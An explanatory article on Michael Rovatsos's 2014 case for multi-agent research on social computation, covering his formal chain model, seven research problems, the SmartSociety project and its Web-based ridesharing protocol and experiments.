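# Michael Rovatsos on Multi-Agent Systems for Social Computation

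## What is social computation, and why did Rovatsos want multi-agent research to take it up?

Michael Rovatsos is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, which he joined as a lecturer in 2004 after a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich. In 2014 he argued that researchers in his field, multi-agent systems, should take up "social computation", by which he meant large-scale collaboration between people and machines through digital media.

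An agent is a person or program that acts on its own information and makes its own choices. In a multi-agent system, several agents interact and none controls all the others. The examples on Rovatsos's University of Edinburgh profile page, *Professor Michael Rovatsos*, include programs that trade on financial markets or bid for advertising space, and people who buy, sell or find work through online platforms. Each agent has its own objectives, and these can conflict. A designer therefore cannot make the whole system run well just by giving orders, and has to choose rules, incentives and procedures that lead the agents to cooperate.

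Two related ideas were already popular when Rovatsos wrote. Crowdsourcing means giving a task to a large, open group of people, usually over the internet. Human computation means giving people the steps of a computation that a program does badly, then combining their answers. *Smart society*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, uses Galaxy Zoo as an example. The project has elements of both ideas. Volunteers classify galaxies in telescope images, answering a question that someone else has set, and astronomers use the results.

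In *Multiagent Systems for Social Computation*, Rovatsos (2014) envisioned more ambitious systems, in which people and machines contribute to varying degrees and the same people both produce and consume parts of the result. He gave three examples. In a ridesharing service, algorithms would help travellers plan routes together and would also manage congestion in the city. A healthcare system would monitor patients and their treatment plans, and use long-term data to prioritise staff time and resources. On a software development platform, companies would outsource production to teams of freelancers, while programs would analyse the code for reusable components and look for patterns in how the developers interacted.

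Different parties judge each of these systems by different standards. For example, a traveller wants a lift, while the city wants fewer cars. Users also keep changing a system after its release. Their behaviour may affect how well a recommender works, or they may combine existing Web services in ways nobody planned. Rovatsos counted this constant adaptation as part of the system's intelligence.

He contrasted this with traditional AI, in which, as he put it, machines imitate human intelligence. In social computation, human and machine intelligence complement each other. That seems to require that people do some things better than machines, and *Towards Hybrid and Diversity-Aware Collective Adaptive Systems* (Giunchiglia, Maltese and colleagues, 2013) lists creativity, judgement, subjective opinion, abstract thinking and scientific reasoning. AI systems have since become strong at several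 of these. But Rovatsos's examples depend on the list less than one might expect, because however capable the software is, only the traveller can decide whether she wants to share a car with a stranger, and she has to turn up at the kerb herself.

Fausto Giunchiglia of the University of Trento and Dave Robertson, a colleague of Rovatsos at Edinburgh, used the phrase "social computation" four years before Rovatsos took it up in 2014. In *The Social Computer* (2010), they imagined a flood in Trentino, an Italian region of about 600,000 people, during which phones would show residents where the water was heading and guide a doctor to an injured person. They remarked that nobody can program people, but that incentives or laws can induce them to behave in certain ways. Rovatsos's contribution was to bring the idea to multi-agent researchers and tell them that they already had many of the tools.

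### The argument of the 2014 paper

Rovatsos made his case in a four-page paper at the 2014 International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). The paper presents a formal model of social computation and seven research problems, and it criticises how people were building social computation applications. Rovatsos wrote that most developers worked ad hoc, and that the programming frameworks available to them mainly helped them connect services and write scripts. One such framework was TurKit, which lets programmers write human-computation algorithms for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online task marketplace. Researchers in distributed computing, human-computer interaction and other areas had taken an interest in social computation, but in his view none of these areas had the theory or the engineering methods that agent researchers had developed for open, decentralised systems.

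He then listed the functions that most existing applications contain, and the agent methods that might serve them:

- Discovery is finding out who is there and what they want, by gathering data, eliciting preferences and building user profiles.
- Assignment is deciding who does what with whom. Agent researchers had methods for distributed search, matchmaking and automated negotiation.
- Execution covers carrying out the task, tracking it, repairing it when it goes wrong and settling disputes. Here Rovatsos pointed to planning for several agents, models of teamwork, and distributed constraint satisfaction, in which agents jointly look for a set of choices that breaks none of the limits they share.
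- Analysis means learning from what happened, through feedback, reputation scores and pattern recognition. Multi-agent learning and models of trust belong here.

In a ridesharing service, these functions would roughly be collecting travel requests, matching drivers with passengers, making the trip, and rating it afterwards. Rovatsos did not match a particular method to discovery. He added that norms and institutions, which agent researchers model as explicit rules of conduct, could regulate the interaction throughout. He said that hardly any existing system had an overall design that covered all four functions, even for a single application.

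Yet the only multi-agent methods that had been used successfully in this domain were those for automated negotiation and distributed decision-making. Most of these were based on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. One case Rovatsos cited concerned incentives for users of online question-and-answer forums. Researchers used even these methods only to design and analyse applications, not to engineer them. Rovatsos found this striking because his field had worked on systems with a similar structure for thirty years.

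The argument has a gap. A ridesharing service has to match people, and agent researchers have methods for matching, but it does not follow that those methods would work better than the code the service's own programmers wrote. Showing that would require building the same application both ways and comparing the two on cost, reliability or user satisfaction. The paper reports no such comparison and no experiment. It also includes no survey of deployed systems to support its claim about which methods had reached them, so that claim is best taken as the judgement of a well-placed insider.

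Perhaps the developers who worked ad hoc chose well, which would be a less flattering explanation for the low uptake. Rovatsos himself wrote that the "bespoke" platforms agent researchers had built were computationally too heavy for interaction on a massive scale and conceptually too involved for developers outside the field. Giunchiglia and colleagues granted that Google and Facebook managed hundreds of millions of users, but said that these systems supported only "crude" interactions such as data entry and search. On that view, ad hoc methods are good enough for simple systems but will fail for richer ones. That could be right, but it is a prediction about systems that Rovatsos described as potential future ones, and a resemblance between functions isn't enough to settle it.

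### Five changes of method

Rovatsos wanted agent researchers to make five changes to how they worked, rather than asking developers to adopt the existing toolkit as it was.

Rovatsos wanted research on social computation to take place under real conditions. He described these systems as "mostly human" because the great majority of the agents are people dealing with one another, while artificial agents provide services such as matchmaking, planning and monitoring. A laboratory test with simulated users leaves out most of the system. He therefore wanted researchers to consider human factors at every stage, rather than bring in a social scientist or usability expert only for selected parts of the design.

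Rovatsos proposed replacing the heavy platforms with the Web, the only distributed infrastructure he knew of that allowed both very large-scale participation and flexible connections between independently built systems. He wanted agent systems to publish and read open data and to follow REST, an architectural style in which programs exchange information through the same few simple requests that a browser uses to fetch a page. Outside developers could then connect their own applications without first learning agent theory. He and two Edinburgh colleagues later built agent protocols this way.

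The third change concerned incentives. Game-theoretic models, the one branch of agent research that Rovatsos credited with success, usually assume that the designer knows what participants want and that participants pursue it rationally. Rovatsos instead thought that researchers could evaluate an incentive only by watching how an actual population responded, and he expected behavioural economics, machine learning and the study of social norms to help explain the response. A traffic example by Giunchiglia and colleagues illustrates this. When sensors detect a jam, the system works out offers for different groups of drivers, such as a free refreshment at the next service station or a change in the road price. It may try the offers on a pilot group first, and it then adjusts them according to what drivers do. Drivers remain free to ignore the offers.

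The meanings of symbols also drift in such systems, because users respond to what a system shows them and their responses change what it shows next. Researchers had tended to give the terms in data and agent messages fixed, idealised definitions. Rovatsos asked instead for models of how changing populations reinterpret symbols over time. He gave no example, but star ratings illustrate the problem. Once passengers give five stars to every tolerable driver, a four-star rating becomes a complaint, even though the software hasn't changed. This proposal was the least developed of the five in the paper. The topic also had a dedicated project, ESSENCE, a European training network on aligning meaning between people and machines, which Rovatsos coordinated from 2013 to 2017.

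Finally, he proposed that the basic unit of analysis should be the collective, a lasting or temporary group of people and machines that performs a task as one unit. These systems often have millions of users, many of whom appear only occasionally, so modelling each individual is infeasible. Researchers could instead sort people into classes with similar motives, skills or behaviour and describe how the classes interact. Mark Hartswood and colleagues give the example of road users in the opening chapter of *Social Collective Intelligence*, edited by Miorandi, Maltese and colleagues. Pedestrians, cyclists, motorists and bus passengers depend on the same roads but want different things from them. However, a model of cyclists in general leaves out the choices of each particular cyclist, and choosing for oneself is what makes someone an agent.

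Rovatsos conceded that none of the five was ground-breaking alone. Together, he wrote, they amount to giving up the design of agents as "pre-specified, fairly predictable entities". This is a large concession, because a planning method that relies on every agent carrying out its step will not work unchanged when some agents may not turn up. The first half of the paper presents the toolkit as a ready resource, and the second half questions many of the assumptions behind it. Both can be true, but then the promised benefit depends on how much of each method can be kept after it is adapted, which only working systems could show.

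### The SmartSociety project

They were to be built in SmartSociety, the EU project that funded the paper. The project ran from 1 January 2013 to 31 December 2016 under grant number 600854, according to TU Wien's *Hybrid and Diversity-Aware Collective Adaptive Systems*. Its budget was about €6.8 million, of which Edinburgh received about €841,000. Rovatsos was Edinburgh's principal investigator, though his University of Edinburgh CV uses the title "Co-Principal Investigator". By his own account, he led the work on "social orchestration", or systems that coordinate collective human activity on online platforms. He was interested in the subject before the grant began. His CV lists a 2011 talk on collective intelligence from a multi-agent perspective, followed by a July 2013 talk in Crete called "Multiagent Systems for Social Computation: The SmartSociety Approach".

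The project wanted to build what it called a "hybrid and diversity-aware collective adaptive system", in which diverse people and machines work together and the system adapts to them. Its CORDIS description is based on compositionality and diversity. Compositionality means that people and machines combine their strengths, for instance when a person interprets data that a machine can only process at a low level. Diversity covers differences in language, culture and interests, including conflicting goals. The partners did not expect to remove these differences. Giunchiglia and colleagues hoped for "good enough" coordination without global consensus.

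Seven universities, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and two companies took part in SmartSociety, which Trento coordinated. According to the project's partner descriptions, Oxford would concentrate on ethical governance, Ben-Gurion University on incentives, and the Vienna University of Technology on programming models for combining human and machine work. Southampton brought expertise in trust and in provenance, the record of where data come from, while Karlstad assessed privacy. DFKI worked on sensing and new forms of interaction. The company U-Hopper was to develop the common platform, and Imaginary, a Milan firm that made learning games, was to test demonstrators with real users. Edinburgh contributed models of social computation, multi-agent reasoning and machine learning. Ognjen Šćekić, a Vienna researcher on the project, told CORDIS that the goal was primarily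 a theoretical basis, with practical applications arising later.

Rovatsos was also one of the five editors of *Social Collective Intelligence*, which Springer published in September 2014, though he has no chapter in it. The book covers foundations, technologies and case studies, on subjects including privacy, reputation, online courses, epidemiology and crisis response. In their *Preface* (2014), Miorandi, Maltese and colleagues call building social collective intelligence systems to meet concrete design objectives essentially a "black art", a phrase Rovatsos also used at AAMAS. They also admit that the field was not yet ready for a textbook.

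### What other agent researchers wanted

A workshop at the same Paris conference offers better evidence that something was missing than agreement among the project's own members. Amit Chopra of Lancaster University and Harko Verhagen of Stockholm University organised the workshop, the first on "Multiagent Foundations of Social Computing". In the call for papers, *CFP*, Chopra (2013) complained that data analytics and business models were driving the excitement about social computing and that a deeper conceptual understanding was lacking. The organisers repeated the complaint almost word for word in the call for Lancaster University's *Second International Workshop on Multiagent Foundations of Social Computing* in 2015.

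Their remedies differed somewhat: Rovatsos saw a lack of engineering principles, while Chopra called for concepts, abstractions and design principles. Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University, who gave the workshop's tutorial, began from relationships between people. According to the abstract in CoMSES Net's *First International Workshop on Multiagent Foundations of Social Computing*, the tutorial would show how to represent social relationships and individual preferences and reason about them in multi-agent terms. The programme at Lancaster University includes talks on how norms emerge, on organisations, and on managing privacy through commitments, which are explicit obligations of one party to another. Norms and organisations also appear in Rovatsos's paper, but as support for carrying out a task.

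Individual agents also kept a larger role at the workshop than Rovatsos gave them. *Social machines for education driven by feedback agents*, by Yee-King, d'Inverno and Noriega, described an online community where people upload recordings of their playing and comment on one another's. Each learner would have a personal software agent that stored their goals, plans and history of feedback, suggested partners or tutors, and compared a performance with an ideal recording to mark where the pulse became uneven. This is a detailed model of one person, whereas Rovatsos recommended models of whole classes of people. The detailed model seems the better choice for a music student, but it is harder to see how it would work for an occasional user of a ridesharing site, about whom the system knows almost nothing.

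The disagreement over platforms was plainer. Rovatsos, Dimitrios Diochnos and Matei Craciun use standard Web architecture instead of agent platforms in their paper for *Advances in Social Computing and Multiagent Systems*, the proceedings of the 2015 workshops in Istanbul (edited by Koch, Guttmann and Busquets, 2015). In the same volume, Matteo Baldoni, Cristina Baroglio and Federico Capuzzimati present a common way to program social commitments on two existing agent platforms, JADE and JaCaMo. Their work helps people who already use such platforms, while Rovatsos wanted to reach developers who never would. Papapanagiotou, Davoust and colleagues (2018) were still concerned with those developers in their AAMAS paper *Social Machines for All*, which describes a trade-off between how accessible a design method is and how much its users can express with it.

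## How does his model describe a computation shared by people and machines?

The 2014 paper's formal model, about a page long, describes how people and programs can compute something together by passing results along a chain. Each member performs one step and hands the result to another member it can reach. Rovatsos wanted to use the model to state research problems precisely, and it does not require a particular implementation.

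Suppose a passenger in Edinburgh needs to be in Glasgow by nine, a program matches travellers, and a driver makes the trip every morning. The model treats all three as agents and represents them as the set A = {1, 2, 3}.

Each agent i has a set Fᵢ of local functions, which can be anything that turns an input into an output, whether or not anyone could write down how. The passenger can turn her need to travel into a request (f₁), the program can turn a request into a proposed ride (f₂), and the driver can turn a proposal into a firm booking (f₃). Nobody has a formula for f₃, and Rovatsos expected the same of many functions that people perform.

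Inputs and outputs are values of variables, such as a price or a pick-up point. Xᵢ is the set of variables that agent i has access to, and it must include all the inputs of that agent's own functions. The driver's set, for example, includes how tired he is, but the program's does not. N(i) is the set of agent i's neighbours, which are the agents it can reach, perhaps because they are acquaintances or turn up in a search. This set also includes i itself. Here the passenger can reach the program, and the program can reach everyone.

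The model also limits each agent i to the set of inputs to a function f that the agent "can (or is willing to)" process, written here as Dᵢ(f).

### One ride as a chain

The group's task is a target function f, which in this case turns a need to travel into an agreed ride. The group computes it as a chain, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁, where the symbol ∘ means that the function on the right goes first. For the ride, f = f₃ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁. Suppose agent i performs step fⱼ on an input x and passes the result to agent h, who performs fⱼ₊₁. Two conditions must hold at every such link:

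- Reachability: the next agent is a neighbour of the current one, so fⱼ ∈ Fᵢ, fⱼ₊₁ ∈ Fₕ and h ∈ N(i).
- Acceptance: both agents can and will process what they receive, so x ∈ Dᵢ(fⱼ) and fⱼ(x) ∈ Dₕ(fⱼ₊₁).

The printed definition of reachability is slightly looser than Rovatsos's explanation in words, which makes clear that he meant one continuous path through the network. The definition requires that, for each step, some agent able to perform it has a neighbour able to perform the next, but that neighbour does not have to be the one that carries on from there.

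In a successful run, the passenger asks to leave at half past seven and offers up to £8. The program proposes a seat in the driver's car for £6, and the passenger accepts. If a timestep lasts one minute and these three steps take two, one and ten minutes, the computation finishes after thirteen timesteps.

If the driver has closed his account, the program cannot reach him (3 ∉ N(2)), so the chain stops after the program's step, even though he would gladly have taken her. A longer chain might still work if a colleague of his uses the service and can pass the proposal on.

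Or suppose he is reachable, but the passenger wants to bring a large dog and he won't allow one in the car. The proposal is a valid input for f₃, but it is outside D₃(f₃), the set of proposals he accepts. The chain fails even though the network works and he is able to drive.

Human agency enters the model only through this restricted set. In every other respect, the driver is a component like the program. This account of agency is thin because it doesn't distinguish between what people cannot do and what they will not do. A driver with a full car and a driver who dislikes dogs both have an input outside their set, but a designer would want to tell them apart, since more money may persuade the second driver but won't give the first another seat. The basic chain also has no step for the program to try someone else after a refusal. *Agent Protocols for Social Computation* (Rovatsos, Diochnos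 and Craciun, 2015) added one a year later, with explicit messages for rejecting a proposal and suggesting another.

### Seven research problems

Rovatsos used the model to state seven problems. The first, synthesis, is finding a chain that computes the target function. In the example the steps were given, but a system might find a better chain, in which the passenger takes a bus to a junction and the driver collects her there. Whether a program can find such chains depends on how it represents the functions, and Rovatsos saw little hope of rigorously describing many of the functions that people compute.

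Verification means checking whether a given chain computes the target, which should be much easier than synthesis. However, the program cannot check whether the driver turned up, or assess an opinion such as the passenger's complaint that he drove too fast. Rovatsos suggested that people could do some of the checking, for example through reputation systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for handing out tasks to people and AI agents, recommends splitting each task until every piece can be verified, for instance with an automated test. This would suit a route calculation. It is harder to see how to split the question of whether the driver was pleasant company into testable parts, and the proposal leaves highly subjective tasks to repeated human feedback.

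Recruitment means finding a set of participants P ⊆ A who will carry out the computation. A program could try every possible group if it had complete information, but it normally doesn't know in advance what people will accept. People also want to know the plan before they join, but the plan depends on who joins.

This can stall a ride that everyone wants. Suppose a trip costs £24, split equally among everyone in the car, and two possible passengers will each pay up to £8. If both come, three people share the cost and each pays £8. If only one comes, she owes £12 and would rather stay at home. Each waits to hear whether the other is coming, and the system cannot tell either of them until the other commits. It is equally consistent for both to join or for neither to join, and nothing in the model selects the better outcome.

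One solution is to let people respond to a specific proposal. In the 2015 protocol, the program proposes a ride with a role for each person, and the ride starts only once all of them have agreed. A passenger can then accept a price of £8 without risking £12. But a ride she has agreed to may become invalid if somebody else rejects it. Tomašev and colleagues go further and have the delegator draw up several plans, match each to the available workers, obtain estimates of cost, duration and success, and keep the alternatives in reserve.

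That may be nearly enough for software, which can quote for thousands of jobs, but people will read only a few proposals. With 100 travellers and three free seats, there are 161,700 possible groups of passengers, so the system has to guess what people would accept before it asks them. *Adaptive open social orchestration* (Ceppi, Andreadis and colleagues, 2016), the final report of the SmartSociety team that Rovatsos led, therefore combined methods for learning preferences with a rule that the system should offer a choice of solutions. It also found that the right negotiation procedure depends on whether people care about measurable properties of the task or only about their companions.

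Recruitment includes offering incentives. The model represents these as variables, such as a payment on completion, that the agent who starts the computation controls. The driver may refuse to take a dog for £6 but accept the same dog for £15. His set of acceptable inputs has not changed, but the program has changed the input so that it falls within that set. The program isn't given the boundary of the set, though, and a driver who notices that refusals bring better offers has a reason to refuse. Payment also can't provide every reason for taking part. *Understanding Human-Machine Networks* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2015) lists helping others and enjoying company among those reasons, to be weighed against the time, effort and loss of privacy involved.

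The remaining problems concern either several computations at once or the quality of computations. For parallel chains, Rovatsos added constraints that compare variables in different chains, using relations such as =, < and >. For example, two passengers who share a car need the same departure time, but a driver who takes them on separate trips must finish one before starting the other. Synchronisation means finding constraints that let all the chains run correctly, which is hard on the Web because two services may independently book the same driver.

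Composition means working out what function the whole system computes, given the chains and their constraints. If every chain finds somebody a cheap lift, the chains together might empty the early bus until the operator cancels it, stranding people who never used the lift service. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, describe experiments in which language-model agents that were each unbiased developed a strong shared bias through repeated interaction. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this bias.

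Optimisation means choosing the social computation (SC) that scores best on some quality measure q, written SC* = arg max q(SC). Rovatsos immediately added the caveat that quality is subjective ("is it fun?"), depends on whose perspective one takes, and keeps changing. To calculate a single q for the ride, somebody must first decide how many minutes of the driver's detour are worth one car fewer on the road. Tomašev and colleagues instead look for a Pareto-optimal choice, meaning that no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Usually many choices meet that condition, and somebody still has to choose among them.

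### People are rarely fixed functions

Rovatsos said the model is deliberately simplified and omits asynchronous processing, non-determinism, hierarchical abstraction and aggregation. These are big omissions for systems he described as mostly human.

Non-determinism is probably the most serious problem with the model. A mathematical function always gives the same output for the same input, but a driver may accept a proposal one day and turn down an identical one the next. One could add further inputs, such as the weather or his mood, until his behaviour looks consistent, but since this can be done for any behaviour, it doesn't help predict what he will do. Probabilities would be more useful. If a ride needs a driver and three passengers, and each independently says yes four times in five, all four agree only about 41% of the time. A designer would want to know that, but the 2014 model has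 no way to express it.

People also answer when it suits them, but the model gives each step a definite number of timesteps. Rovatsos and colleagues handled this in software by storing messages so that a reply could arrive at any time. Their formal definitions still assumed that all agents share a clock.

The lack of aggregation fits poorly with Rovatsos's advice, in the same paper, to study collectives rather than individuals. A chain can poll people one by one and have a central agent combine their answers, but that still describes each person separately. Casadei (2023) observes in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* that researchers generally use "collective" for groups of similar members and "composite" for unlike parts with specific functions. By this usage, the model suits a composite such as the ride much better than a collective such as the city's commuters.

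Rovatsos stated his seven problems without proving any results about them, which is reasonable for a four-page paper. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing theorems about distributed computation to human societies. Under one of these theorems, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that agents all reach the same decision if messages can take any length of time and even one agent may fail. When people arrange to share a car, one dead phone can therefore leave the others unable to settle whether the ride is on, unless the service sets a deadline and treats silence as refusal. The 2014 model cannot express this theorem because it leaves out asynchrony.

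Another result is that when people value indivisible goods in combination, using prices to find the best allocation can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of goods. For example, a commuter may want a lift to work only if she also gets one home. With a similar result about recruitment, designers would know when to stop looking for a perfect match.

However, the existing theory would not simply fill the gap. Hamilton and colleagues consider distributed computation by agents who prefer some outcomes to others largely unexplored. The driver who refuses the dog is such an agent, because he is acting on a preference rather than malfunctioning. The 2014 model can represent him, although it comes with no proofs about him.

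Later accounts of human-machine groups describe the connections between agents in more detail than N(i), which records only whether one agent can reach another. Hemmatian and colleagues distinguish links between people, between AI agents, and between a person and an AI agent, which differ in speed, reliability and trust. They conjecture that when one person directs many AI agents, output grows but so does the amount that person has to check. In the 2014 model, a person could have a thousand agents as neighbours without any added work. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, describe these groups using three connected layers, one each for thought, physical contact and information exchange, within a changing environment.

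A more serious problem for the model is evidence that people change their behaviour when machines are present. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people cooperated less once they knew they were dealing with bots. Replacing a human dispatcher with a program might therefore change which proposals the driver accepts, even if the proposals stay the same. The model could include the sender's identity as another input, but somebody would then have to measure its effect in groups of realistic size.

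Such measurements are scarce. Hemmatian and colleagues write that no formal account yet explains how differences between human and machine cognition scale up to group behaviour. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), much of what researchers know about cooperation between people and AI comes from studies of one person with one machine, a smaller group than a driver, three passengers and a matching program.

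## How did the project coordinate people and software over the Web?

Rovatsos and colleagues based their 2015 design on an interaction protocol, which specifies what messages agents may send and in what order. They also built a way to run it on an ordinary Web server.

Their example is a ridesharing service. The drivers and passengers are "peers", SmartSociety's word for the human or machine members of a collective. They deal with an orchestrator, a software agent that proposes joint plans to peers and collects their answers. The "team task protocol" between them runs as follows:

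1. Each peer advertises what it can do, such as drive a car or occupy a passenger seat.
2. A peer who wants to travel sends a request with her starting point, her destination and any constraints, such as a price limit.
3. The orchestrator looks for requests that fit together. It sends the people concerned a proposed ride with a time, a price and a role for each of them, or replies that it has found no solution.
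4. Each peer agrees or rejects. A peer who tries to agree after somebody else has rejected the ride learns that it is no longer valid.
5. Once everyone has agreed, the orchestrator tells them to start.
6. During and after the trip, peers can report progress and rate the ride.

Every type of message has preconditions, which must be true for the sender, and effects on what the receiver knows. A message is admissible if its type is allowed to follow the previous one, its preconditions and effects hold, and its contents are consistent with what the agents have already settled in that exchange. For example, the orchestrator can't start a ride at £8 after the passenger has agreed to the same ride at £6.

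Rovatsos and colleagues deliberately left two flaws in the protocol. A peer who has already agreed never hears that somebody else has rejected the ride, and the negotiation has no time limit, so a peer may wait forever for someone who doesn't answer.

### Messages as entries in shared stores

Agent platforms usually deliver each message from one agent to another. With a hundred peers, the orchestrator would have to hold a hundred conversations, track the progress of each, and send the same proposal to many peers. It would also have to keep the conversations open as long as anyone might still reply or leave a rating.

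The central change in the 2015 design is that agents no longer send messages to each other. They write them into stores on the Web, one for each type of message, and other agents look there for anything addressed to them. They do this over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages. Each entry is linked to the entries that answer it. An agent can perform four operations on a store:

- *get* returns the messages addressed to that agent.
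- *add* puts in a new message, if the agent is its sender.
- *del* deletes a message, again only if the agent is its sender.
- *mod* replaces a message, by deleting the old version and adding a new one.

A driver and passenger can read the same proposal, and either can answer it hours later without anyone keeping a connection open. Rovatsos and colleagues proved that one *add*, followed by a *get* from every receiver, gives the agents the same information as sending the message would, as long as nothing else changes in the meantime. This requires one extra operation per receiver, and agents must keep checking the stores for updates.

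Rovatsos and colleagues traced their shared boards back to the blackboard systems of early distributed AI and to Linda, a language for coordinating programs through common data. Unlike this earlier work, they kept the protocol, with its rules about which messages may follow which, and changed only how agents exchange them. They also left the agents' own programs alone. OpenKnowledge, an earlier platform by Robertson, Giunchiglia and others, could execute protocols directly, but its coordinators also ran the agents' processes.

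### When a passenger rejects a ride the driver has accepted

In the paper's worked example with four peers, the orchestrator finds two possible rides for one driver, one with passenger A and one with passenger B, and none for the fourth peer. The driver agrees to take B, who then rejects the ride.

In the original protocol, the driver would hear nothing and might keep his morning free for a trip that would not happen. A designer could add a message telling him, but the driver would then need a way back to the ride with A, and each further change like this would need its own path through the protocol. With message stores, the proposal for the ride with A is still there, and he can agree to it. The orchestrator can delete the proposal for the ride with B, so that the driver finds it gone the next time he checks. Or the designer could let B edit the proposal, perhaps to leave half an hour later,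 so that the ride could still go ahead.

If the orchestrator deleted only the proposal, the driver's agreement to it would remain in a separate store. No sequence of messages that the protocol allows could produce an agreement without a proposal, and a program that counts agreements might still count this one. The orchestrator therefore also has to delete everything that followed from the proposal. Rovatsos and colleagues proved that every message left after such a deletion was valid when its sender wrote it.

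That guarantee applies only to the records. If the driver has meanwhile turned away a neighbour because his car was full, deleting records will not bring that passenger back. The deletion also removes B's rejection, which is one of the successors, so an orchestrator that kept no other record could offer B the same ride again. The prototype sent its operations to a separate provenance server, which could preserve the rejection.

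A further difficulty is that, under the basic rule, only a sender can delete a message. Rovatsos and colleagues recognised that the orchestrator would therefore need special permission to remove the agreement the driver had sent. In *Governing Agents on the Web*, Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues make the related point that effective power in Web systems generally lies with the server, which can hide information or reject requests. The stores spare developers from learning an agent platform, but whoever runs the server still controls what the driver can read.

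Nor do the stores repair the missing time limit, so somebody still has to choose a deadline.

### Two experiments with simulated travellers

Rovatsos and colleagues tested a single-server prototype from the first request to the start of the ride. In the first experiment, they created up to ten groups of 6, 9 or 12 simulated agents, with two passengers for every driver. Requests matched only within a group. The orchestrator generated a separate ride for each pairing of a driver with a possible set of passengers, giving (2^p − 1)d rides for p passengers and d drivers. There are 2^p ways to include or leave out each passenger, and subtracting 1 excludes the case with no passengers.

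| Agents in group | Passengers | Drivers | Rides per group | Rides in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 30 | 300 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 189 | 1,890 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 1,020 | 10,200 |

They ran each configuration 20 times. With 120 agents, matchmaking took each agent about 50 seconds on average and negotiation about 80 seconds, including two-second pauses between steps.

Passenger agents accepted every ride, while driver agents accepted only a ride with all the passengers in their group. These rules generated a lot of traffic, which suited a test of the server. They also guaranteed that every group had a ride all its members would accept. No passenger disliked a driver or changed her mind, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reach agreement.

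Rovatsos and colleagues considered the load representative of a very large real application, because the simulated agents acted within seconds of each other and real users take much longer. That is reasonable for messages per minute but less convincing for matchmaking, where the difficulty depends on how many requests are compatible. Ten separate groups of 12 produce 10,200 rides, but if all 80 passengers had been compatible with all 40 drivers, the same formula would have given about 5 × 10²⁵.

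The formula lets one driver take any number of passengers, but real cars have limited seats, which would slow this growth. With three free seats per car, the 80 passengers and 40 drivers could form about 3.4 million rides, still more than 300 times as many as in the largest test.

The second experiment used 45 agents in five groups of nine. Rovatsos and colleagues lengthened the pause between an agent's steps from 2 seconds to 5, 10 and 20, partly to imitate temporary network failures. When the pauses were ten times as long, the whole process took three to four times as long, while negotiation took only one and a half to two times as long. The orchestrator could use the pauses to catch up on its work. This is encouraging for a service whose users reply slowly, but the experiment did not include passengers who never answered.

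Both experiments show that the message stores worked at this scale. Rovatsos and colleagues also claimed "significant advantages in terms of scalability and robustness", but they tested only the new design. To support this claim, they would have needed to run the same rides on a conventional agent platform.

### The SmartSociety platform

*SmartSociety* (2015), by Scekic, Miorandi and colleagues including Rovatsos, describes the larger platform on which the project's applications ran. The PeerManager component stores profiles of people and programs, and can search them even when two people describe the same skill in different words. SmartCom delivers messages by email, Twitter or a phone app, according to each peer's preferences. The Orchestration Manager makes plans and gets people to agree to them. Other components handle incentives and provenance. All the components communicate through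 Web interfaces, and developers can run them on different machines.

Composition, one of the three parts of the Orchestration Manager's work, means generating the plans that satisfy everyone's constraints. The manager repeats this whenever a request arrives or changes. A passenger may belong to no plan until a driver posts a suitable offer, which can create several plans with different sets of passengers. If that driver cancels, every plan that includes them becomes invalid.

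During negotiation, people can provisionally accept several plans and can withdraw until everyone in one plan has confirmed. This suits travellers better than the simulated agents' behaviour, because a passenger can keep a second ride in reserve while she waits for the first driver. However, her acceptance is less useful to that driver because she can withdraw it.

Execution means monitoring the chosen plan as people carry it out. For rides, the platform leaves the trip to the people in the car, then collects their ratings for use in later matching.

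The team tried the platform with two applications that found participants in different ways. SmartShare used an open call, in which drivers and passengers volunteered. Students and staff at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used it from late 2014 to early 2015. Of the 150 people who registered, 84 reached a ridesharing agreement through the application.

Unlike the simulations, the pilot had real users, and more than half of them found a match. But Scekic and colleagues do not report how many of the agreed trips took place, or how many of these people would have shared a car anyway. A campus is also a favourable place for such a service, since many users have the same destination and some already know each other.

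The other application, AskSmartSociety!, looked for suitable people and programs whenever a user asked a question. In the paper's example, a visitor to Milan wants a nearby restaurant that has a garden, serves gluten-free meals and will be showing his team's match. Software can list the restaurants with gardens, and local people can then say which ones meet the other requirements. The working version could call on Google, Twitter and people with an Android app. Selected staff and students at the University of Trento tried it, but the team ran no full user study, so this case shows only that the platform could assemble groups of people and programs.

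Scekic and colleagues also tested how fast the platform could deliver messages. They simulated 1 to 100 applications exchanging a million messages with up to 1,000 peers, and ran each test ten times on a computer with 4 GB of memory. The platform handled 3,000 to 5,000 messages a second. People answer far more slowly than that, so delivery was unlikely to delay a ride. Composition was the more serious constraint, and the paper's evidence on it came from the same ridesharing simulations, with up to 120 agents.

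### A programming model for collectives

The team next tried to make these functions easy for outside developers to use. Scekic, Schiavinotto and colleagues, again including Rovatsos, presented the first version in *Programming Model Elements for Hybrid Collaborative Adaptive Systems* (2015). A developer writes a Java program that creates a "collective-based task", a software object that finds possible participants, composes plans, negotiates and supervises execution. The developer chooses the rule for agreement, such as consensus or a simple majority, and how the program responds to a failure. It might stop, repeat the step or look for new people.

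In one example, a program recruits people to build a piece of software. It finds a group of Java developers and asks them to take part. The first half to accept write the code, and the rest can then test it. The programmer handles these groups as units and cannot see or pick their individual members. Scekic and colleagues intended this design to discourage programmers from treating people as mere processing nodes. The design also puts into practice Rovatsos's proposal to make the collective the basic unit, although each member still decides individually whether to join.

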